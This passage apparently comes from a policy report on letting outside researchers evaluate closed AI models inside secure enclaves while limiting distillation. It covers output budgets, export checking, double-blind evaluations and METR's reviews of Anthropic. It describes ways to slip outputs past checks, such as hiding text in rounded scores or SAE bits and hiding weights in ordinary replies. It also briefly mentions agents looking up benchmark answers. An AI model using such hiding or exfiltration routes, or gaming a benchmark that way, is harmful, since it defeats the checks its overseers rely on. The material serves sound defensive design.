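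The ordinary user waited 23 percent longer, well within the twofold limit that Dziedzic and colleagues set. The copier who used photographs from another set waited about 160 times as long. But the copier who used relevant photographs waited almost no extra time and made the best copy, partly by training on further photographs that the model had not labeled. The method therefore mainly slows copying by people who lack good prompts. Outside researchers resemble the copier with relevant photographs, because a good benchmark consists of relevant, well-chosen questions.

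Dziedzic and colleagues did not test language models, and their way of measuring information would be hard to apply to them because it relies on auxiliary models voting on one of ten labels, while two good essays may share hardly a sentence. Training even 50 auxiliary models the size of a leading model would also cost far more than the protection is worth.

A later proposal, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), measures information by how much of the range of possible outputs a user has covered. It protects encoders, which are models that turn an input into a list of numbers, and can lower the quality of their outputs as coverage grows. Applied to language models, this method could penalize a broad benchmark more than an attempt to copy one narrow skill, because the benchmark covers many subjects while the copying stays in a small area.

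*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) calculates how many attempts it would take to extract a given passage from a language model. However, it covers memorized text, and a skill can't be recovered word for word as a passage can. No one appears to have published a test of information-based budgets against distillation of a language model.

An operator could still set rough weights by hand. A refusal might count as zero, an ordinary answer as one unit per token, and a full reasoning trace on a protected skill as ten units per token. These weights would be guesses until someone trained student models on each kind of output and compared the gains, but they would still be more sensible than counting a refusal and a working attack program at the same rate.

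### Whether the purposes stay separate

Setting a budget for each purpose doesn't change how useful a transcript is for training a student model. In the second row of the worked example, the evaluator uses every token for the approved evaluation and still ends up with 10,000 full reasoning traces, which is the top of the estimated range for copying a narrow skill that the student lacks.

The budget does keep those traces on the agreed subject, so a developer who mainly wants to protect its model's skill at long software projects loses little by approving a study of medical advice. The protection fails when the approved project tests the skill the developer wants to protect. This will happen often, because evaluators concentrate on dangerous skills and developers want to keep those skills from spreading. For such projects, the second limits in the table of units, especially the one on visible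 reasoning, have to provide most of the protection.

An operator still can't tell a researcher's purpose from the outputs, but a protocol lets it check whether the prompts match the task file, which is easier. A program can do this for a fixed benchmark, but a person would have to check samples from red-teaming or agent work, because new text enters the conversation at every step.

A dishonest researcher could also write the protocol around the prompts that a copier wants. A preference study with 10,000 programming questions would look legitimate. To guard against this, the operator could draw the tasks at random from a larger pool that the researcher proposes. This would do little harm to an honest evaluation, since Miller's formula already assumes that the questions are a random sample. It would hinder a copier who, like Le and colleagues, hopes to save queries by choosing only the most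 useful questions, though a researcher could get around it by filling the whole pool with useful questions.

Separate budgets also add up, as separate caps do. If five laboratories each receive 2,000 full traces on finding software flaws, they receive 10,000 in total, even though each budget may look modest.

The remedy is for the operator to also track the total output released on each protected skill across all projects and institutions. The total has to cover everyone because the operator may not know which researchers share files. It should include repeats as well, given what Yu and colleagues found.

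Under a shared total, early projects can use up the outputs that later ones need. A laboratory that wants to check another's surprising result might find none left. Operators can reduce this problem by letting several teams study the same transcripts. If the five laboratories worked from one set of 2,000 traces, the total would stay at 2,000.

Exploratory work fits the procedure worst, because researchers often can't say what they need until they have seen some results. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), researchers used 5,000 runs on a single image to find that about 50 were enough for a stable average. They couldn't have justified that sample size to a reviewer in advance, because they needed the test's result to do so.

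Such a test needs only one prompt, and the runs produce mostly scores, so an operator could allow it freely if the budget used the right units. Other exploratory work can proceed in stages. The operator might grant 2 million tokens after asking few questions, then grant more once the researcher can describe the first results. AISI's stopping tool could end the later stages early.

Staged budgets work less well for red-teaming, where the important attack may come after thousands of failures that give no reason to continue. Any fixed number of attempts per behavior is therefore partly arbitrary, and the operator should say so. The researcher's report should give the number of attempts, so that readers don't conclude the model is safe when the researcher may only have run out of budget.

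### Signs of a failing budget

A budget that is too tight visibly affects the research before anyone complains. Evaluators cut tasks, publish wide confidence intervals or stop reading transcripts. Some buy ordinary commercial access and finish the work there, where they may not see the model reasoning they need. If most projects request an increase and the operator grants nearly all the requests, the original calculation is wrong and the requests only cause delay.

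Large unused balances suggest that budgets are too large. If the typical project uses a fifth of its allowance, the rest adds nothing to the research, but anyone who stole a researcher's login could use it. Operators should lower the next budget rather than punish the researcher, because punishment would teach researchers to use up their balances.

Other signs appear in the mix of units:

- **New prompts late in a project.** An evaluation that should be repeating its tasks begins to run different ones.
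- **Longer replies than in the pilot.** The researcher may be packing several problems into one prompt or asking for extra explanation.
- **Traces nobody analyzes.** A researcher requests full reasoning but reports only scores.
- **A shift between categories.** Applicants begin to describe evaluations as red-teaming because red-teaming gets a larger allowance.

All of these have innocent explanations, and an honest project that changes unexpectedly may show several, so they are reasons to ask the researcher about them.

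A researcher can follow the protocol exactly and still train a student model on the output afterwards. This would be the most serious failure, and it would not appear in the logs. To estimate the danger, a developer can regularly train a good open model on all the output it has released on a protected skill and measure how much the model improves. If the gain is larger than the loss the developer was willing to accept, the budgets are too large, even if every project has stayed within its own.

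## Keeping outputs inside the enclave and deciding what leaves

Nobody can train an outside student model on text that never leaves the enclave. The operator could therefore let researchers generate as much output as they need, give them the means to analyze it inside, and restrict only what they export. An evaluator could run a benchmark index that produces 275 million tokens and export only one page of scores. Other researchers may need to export more, depending on what they study.

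### What each kind of research has to take out

| Research | Work done inside | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | running and scoring tasks, searching transcripts for cheating | scores, margins of error, a few excerpts |
| Red-teaming | generating and judging attacks | success rates, numbers of attempts, descriptions of what worked |
| Preference data | showing answers to raters, training a reward model | votes, measurements of length and style |
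| Model as judge | grading answers, reading the judge's explanations | rates of agreement with human judges |
| Interpretability | recording activations, training probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | measurements, charts, sometimes a finished probe |

Evaluations fit this arrangement best. A program can compare answers with a key or run tests on the model's code, and a second AI model can search every transcript for signs of cheating. A person can then read the suspicious ones on a locked screen, which displays text but doesn't allow copying or saving. People could not read every transcript, since 200 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 100 hours at 250 words a minute.

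Someone photographing the screen with a hidden camera would be much faster than an honest reader. At 500 words per screen, the 10 million tokens in the narrow-skill example fill about 15,000 screens, which would take about 21 hours to photograph at one every five seconds. The 60,000 tokens that may be enough to bring out an existing skill would take less than eight minutes. A locked screen therefore needs a supervised room, or at least a log of which pages each researcher opened and how quickly.

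Red-teamers have to tell the developer exactly how an attack worked, but the developer's staff can read the transcript inside the enclave. The public mostly needs to know how often attacks succeeded and what kind they were. If everything else stays in the enclave, so do the detailed answers on weapons or hacking that a developer least wants to release.

Preference research is harder to keep inside an enclave. A panel of 20 raters can work on locked screens, but a public site such as Arena shows every answer to people at home, so an export limit can't apply to it. Projects that use public sites still need a limit on how much output the model produces. Researchers who study only the votes can export them, and those who study the wording of the answers can measure it inside the enclave.

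Interpretability researchers gain the most from keeping outputs inside the enclave, because they can record 20 terabytes of activations, train a sparse autoencoder on them and delete them without exporting any.

### How small an export can be

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tasks once each, and each transcript has 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer.

| What leaves | Size |
|---|---|
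| The overall success rate | about 10 bits |
| Pass or fail on each task | 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes |
| Pass or fail, plus one of 16 explanations | 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes |
| 20 complete transcripts | 800 kilobytes |
| All the answers without the reasoning | 8 megabytes |
| All the transcripts | 40 megabytes |

The transcripts take up 320,000 times as much space as the pass-or-fail results. The limit of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) holds even if the researcher is dishonest. Someone who replaced every result with hidden text could fit in only about 31 tokens.

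A small export of scores is harmless only if the scores rate the closed model's own work. Grades that the closed model gives to someone else's answers can be used to train another model. Hong and colleagues trained a student model in mathematics with about 136,000 such grades, which would fit in about 136 kilobytes at one byte each. An operator can therefore let researchers export their scores of the model's work freely, but has to strictly limit the export of grades produced by the model.

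### Why a limit sized for weights is too loose

Developers already restrict outbound data to protect their weights. In a May 2025 report on its stricter security standard, Anthropic listed controls on outbound bandwidth among its protections. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) described their purpose as preventing anyone from stealing the entire set of weights.

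For a one-terabyte model, an operator might accept the loss of 1 percent of the weights, or 10 gigabytes, because a thief can't run a model with 99 percent of it missing. But text is useful in much smaller amounts:

- 10 gigabytes ÷ 40 megabytes = 250

The limit would let out 250 sets of transcripts, each large enough to teach a narrow skill. To stop even one set, the operator would have to limit exports to less than 0.004 percent of the size of the weights.

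Better detection of stolen weights doesn't close this gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, this attacker could take a one-terabyte model in about a day. The paper's detector recomputes how likely the real model was to choose each token, given the random seed, and flags text the model probably wouldn't have written. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

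Genuine output passes this test, and it is what someone copying the model wants. At the same rate of traffic, 40 megabytes would leave in about 3.5 seconds. Research exports therefore need their own channel, with a limit in kilobytes for most projects and a few megabytes for those that have to release text.

### How research data centers check exports

Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Secure research environments let approved researchers analyze confidential records, such as health data, without taking them away. Many use the Five Safes, a framework for judging whether the people, project, setting, data and outputs are each safe, which grew out of work at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. An AI enclave covers the setting, and vetting and protocols cover the people and projects, but a closed model's operator would have to build the output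 check almost from nothing.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the procedure at OpenSAFELY, a system for analyzing English patient records. After running an analysis, researchers view the results inside the secure environment and check them for anything that could identify a patient. They then request release, and an output checker decides whether the file is safe. Neither the researchers nor the checkers can see the raw records. The checkers have handled most requests in under seven days, and most checks take less than 30 minutes.

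Environments of this kind typically have two expert staff check each output, which is a significant expense and a possible bottleneck, according to DARE UK's *SACRO*. The same source describes a British project to automate part of the work. The project's software gives researchers immediate feedback on common kinds of output and shows checkers all the files together with a traffic-light rating, according to Oldfield and Green's *SACRO* (2024).

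These figures allow a rough estimate of staffing. If an enclave has 40 projects that each make one request a week, and two people each spend half an hour on every request, checking takes 40 hours a week, or about one full-time job. A large developer can afford that. The delay is a greater problem. Some evaluations last less than a week, so the operator would need a faster route for simple tables of scores.

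Outputs need checking even when the researchers have been vetted. Lifebit, a company that supplies secure research environments, describes an incident at UK Biobank in May 2026 in which approved researchers exported data on individual participants through the platform's normal workflow. The people, projects and setting had all passed their own checks. Lifebit has a commercial interest in this lesson, but approved researchers are likely enough to make honest mistakes in any enclave.

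### Export review for a closed model

An operator could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. The researcher lists the planned exports in the protocol, with a format and maximum size for each, such as a table with 1,000 rows and three columns.
2. The researcher prepares the file inside and runs the operator's checking program on it. The program compares the file with the list and searches it for text the model generated.
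3. The program releases files that match the list and contain only rounded numbers. It blocks weights, raw activations and long passages of model output, and sends everything else to a person.
4. The checker reads the file, asks about anything unclear, and releases it, shortens it or refuses it with a reason.
5. The operator keeps a copy and adds any model output to the running totals for the project and for each protected skill.

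Statisticians round figures so that nobody can work out an individual's value. An enclave operator should also round scores, to leave less room for hidden text. Computers usually store a score in eight bytes, so a table of 10,000 scores takes 80 kilobytes and could conceal about 20,000 tokens. Rounding each score to two decimal places reduces that to about 2,000 tokens.

Statisticians also look for differencing, where someone subtracts one harmless table from another and recovers a single person's data. A similar risk in an enclave is that small exports on one skill add up across projects. A checker can see this only from the totals in the last step.

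Other things a checker has to look for have no equivalent in statistics:

- grades the closed model has given to answers from outside
- instructions from successful attacks on dangerous subjects
- reasoning traces presented as the researcher's own notes
- text inside images, file names or the hidden fields of a document

Paraphrased traces are the hardest to catch. A program can find text that matches the model's stored output word for word, but a dishonest researcher could have another model reword the output first and still use it to train a student model. The best protection is probably a limit on how much prose a project may export, whoever wrote it. A research paper of 10,000 words is about 13,000 tokens, so an allowance of 50,000 tokens would leave room for the paper, an appendix and some correspondence.

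Even good human checkers can't review large exports. Forty megabytes of transcripts contain about 7.5 million words, which would take one person 500 hours to read. Hiring more statisticians wouldn't be enough, because checkers also need to know a subject such as hacking well enough to recognize a useful example.

### Trained tools that carry an ability out

A limit on exported text doesn't block the most direct way to copy a model from inside an enclave. A researcher could generate answers, train a student model on them there, and export the student. Jiang's method of distillation changes only a small set of added weights, perhaps 40 million for a model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill an 80-megabyte file containing nothing that looks like a transcript.

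Training a reward model inside the enclave keeps the grades there, but anyone who exported the finished reward model could go on grading new answers without limit. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up 3.4 gigabytes, so an operator who limits other exports to a few megabytes would have to approve it as an exception.

Secure data centers have faced a version of this problem. *SACRO* (Smith, 2023) includes trained AI models, along with tables and charts, among the exports from a secure environment. The concern there is that a model may have memorized patients' data. Operators of an AI enclave have to worry about what the tool can do, which a search for memorized text would not reveal.

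Before releasing a reward model, the operator could test directly whether it would carry some of the closed model's ability out of the enclave. The operator would use the reward model inside the enclave to train an open student model on the protected skill, then train a second student on the same skill with an open judge. If the first student improves clearly more than the second, the reward model does carry some of that ability. The test takes computing time, but it measures the leakage the developer cares about.

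Probes and SAEs, which are of little use without the original model, pass this test easily, while natural language autoencoders may fail it. An SAE has a different weakness. One with 3.2 billion numbers has room for hidden text, because changing the last binary digit of each number would hardly affect how it works:

- 3.2 billion numbers × 1 bit = 400 megabytes, or about 100 million tokens

That is ten times the narrow-skill example. The operator could overwrite the last digits with random ones, though a careful thief might hide the text elsewhere in the file. It would be safer to leave large tools in the enclave and let other researchers use them there. Small probes of about 20 kilobytes can leave after an ordinary check.

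### Systems that already send the experiment to the model

Interpretability researchers already work this way with openly available models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs large models for people who lack the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a tool called NNsight. NNsight turns the experiment into an intervention graph, a description of what to read or change inside the model as it runs. NDIF runs the graph on its own machines and sends back the results. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), accepts requests written with NNsight and runs them in the order they arrive.

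NDIF exists to share expensive hardware, and its operators have little reason to limit what comes back from an open model. Its design would be useful for a closed model because each experiment is fully described as a graph before it runs. A checking program could read the graph, calculate how many numbers the experiment would return, and reject any experiment that would return a full recording.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data the analyst can't see, has tested enclaves with AI developers and government institutes. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) presents two case studies of OpenMined's work, one with AISI and one with the Christchurch Call on the algorithms that recommend social media posts.

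In AISI's 2024 pilot with Anthropic, each side first published a mock version of what it wanted to protect. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the researcher wrote the evaluation against the mock versions and submitted the code with policies for what went in, how it ran and what came out. Both organizations reviewed and signed everything. The enclave then ran the test, sent the results only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

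The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the other 96 percent of the time discussing and approving the job. The test used only the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so it is weak evidence of how much computing larger jobs would need. It is better evidence that two organizations need time to reach agreement even when nothing confidential is involved.

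### Who gets to see the research

An ordinary enclave protects the host more than the researcher. The host's staff may be able to read the researcher's questions and code, and learn of an embarrassing result before publication. A developer that sees the questions could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test for its next model.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind ran a pilot to address this, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set on harmful content in Singapore.

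The enclave's processor makes this secrecy possible. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that encrypts everything in its working memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending in anything confidential. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. If one side hides part of its code, a program confirms that the hidden part uses only commands from an agreed list. The two sides also decide in advance who will receive the result.

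Export review is harder when Google cannot see the evaluators' material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either, so it could not have checked what left. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them. Google risked little by letting the responses leave, since they were a small model's answers to questions about hazards. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can protect weights and test questions at once, but it did not try to keep the outputs inside.

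The host and evaluator can resolve this conflict by reviewing the program that produces the export. If both approve code that returns exactly 1,000 pass-or-fail results, the host knows that at most 1,000 bits will leave and doesn't have to see any of them. This works for automatic scoring but not for excerpts or other free text, which would need to be checked by an independent person both sides trust.

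Trask and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the pilot's security. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Google's own services also verified the enclave's fingerprint. Both gaps mainly expose the evaluator's questions to Google, and neither makes it easier for an evaluator to take out more than the two sides agreed.

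The enclave's computing overhead depends on the size of the model. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent, but they take that figure from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their pilot used one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them. Pour Demain's test on GLM-5.1 is a better guide for large models, and it found a slowdown of 33 to 38 percent. If a job takes 38 percent longer and the price rises in proportion, a benchmark run that costs $8,708 outside the enclave would cost about $12,000 inside it.

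In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that confidential evaluations needed to become significantly more efficient before they would suit leading models. A third more computing time now seems acceptable for most evaluations. Projects that move their analysis inside the enclave also add the cost of doing that work there, including training any reward models or SAEs, and the operator and researcher should agree beforehand who pays.

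### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has examined confidential material at Anthropic several times in 2026, and its reviewers saw far more than they were allowed to publish. They worked with the company's documents and data outside an enclave, but they faced the same question of what could leave.

The early reviews left out little. For one in March, Anthropic gave METR a version of its sabotage risk report with five passages that were not in the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR said that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

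For their October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but say they did not change any of their conclusions.

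The largest review looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason: the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

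METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

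*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the company was to the factor-of-2 threshold.

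An enclave agreement could copy the terms of the November review. Under those terms, the host may withhold evidence, but the researcher may always publish the conclusion, say that evidence was withheld, and describe what kind. Giving the host a veto over publication is much worse, even if the host never uses it, because a researcher who needs permission to publish may soften the criticism, and readers couldn't tell.

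These terms still leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop that way, partly because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. The November assessment supports this argument. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

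### Letting others check the results

The most serious drawback of keeping outputs inside the enclave is the loss of open replication. Because Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of their agent tests rather than only a table of scores, anyone can search the logs for more faults like the agents looking up answers and the scaffold leaking test examples.

The enclave's signed fingerprint can prove to outsiders that a particular program, run on a particular model, produced the published scores. This rules out invented results, but it would not have exposed the faulty scaffold, because that was the program Kapoor and colleagues meant to run.

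Releasing a sample of transcripts exposes common faults. The operator should draw the sample at random, so that neither the researcher nor the host can pick convenient examples. If a fault affects 10 percent of rollouts, a sample of 20 transcripts has an 88 percent chance of including it. If the fault affects 1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent. Twenty transcripts are fewer than the 100 examples that may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. But five projects that each release 20 transcripts on the same skill would reach 100, so samples have to count toward the shared total.

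An operator that delays release can publish all the transcripts. It stores them until they would be of little use to someone trying to copy the model, for instance because an openly available model does as well on the same skill. This test is better than a fixed date, because nobody knows how long a model will stay ahead. Delayed transcripts are still useful in scholarly disputes about method, but they come too late for a regulator who has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

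For urgent decisions, a second team can work inside the enclave, where it can read every transcript the first team produced without adding to the exports, and rerun part of the evaluation. If it reran 200 of the 1,000 tasks and the success rate was 50 percent, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the rerun could expose a badly wrong score but not a subtle error. The team is therefore likely to find more problems by reading the transcripts than by rerunning tasks.

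For the second team to be useful, the developer has to keep the same version of the model available, since a newer one may behave differently, and someone other than the host should choose the team. Fully repeating a review as large as METR's would take about 27 more person-weeks, so most projects would get a shorter check of the few results on which a decision depends. The public would still have to trust the people who went inside, but it could compare two independent readings of the same evidence.
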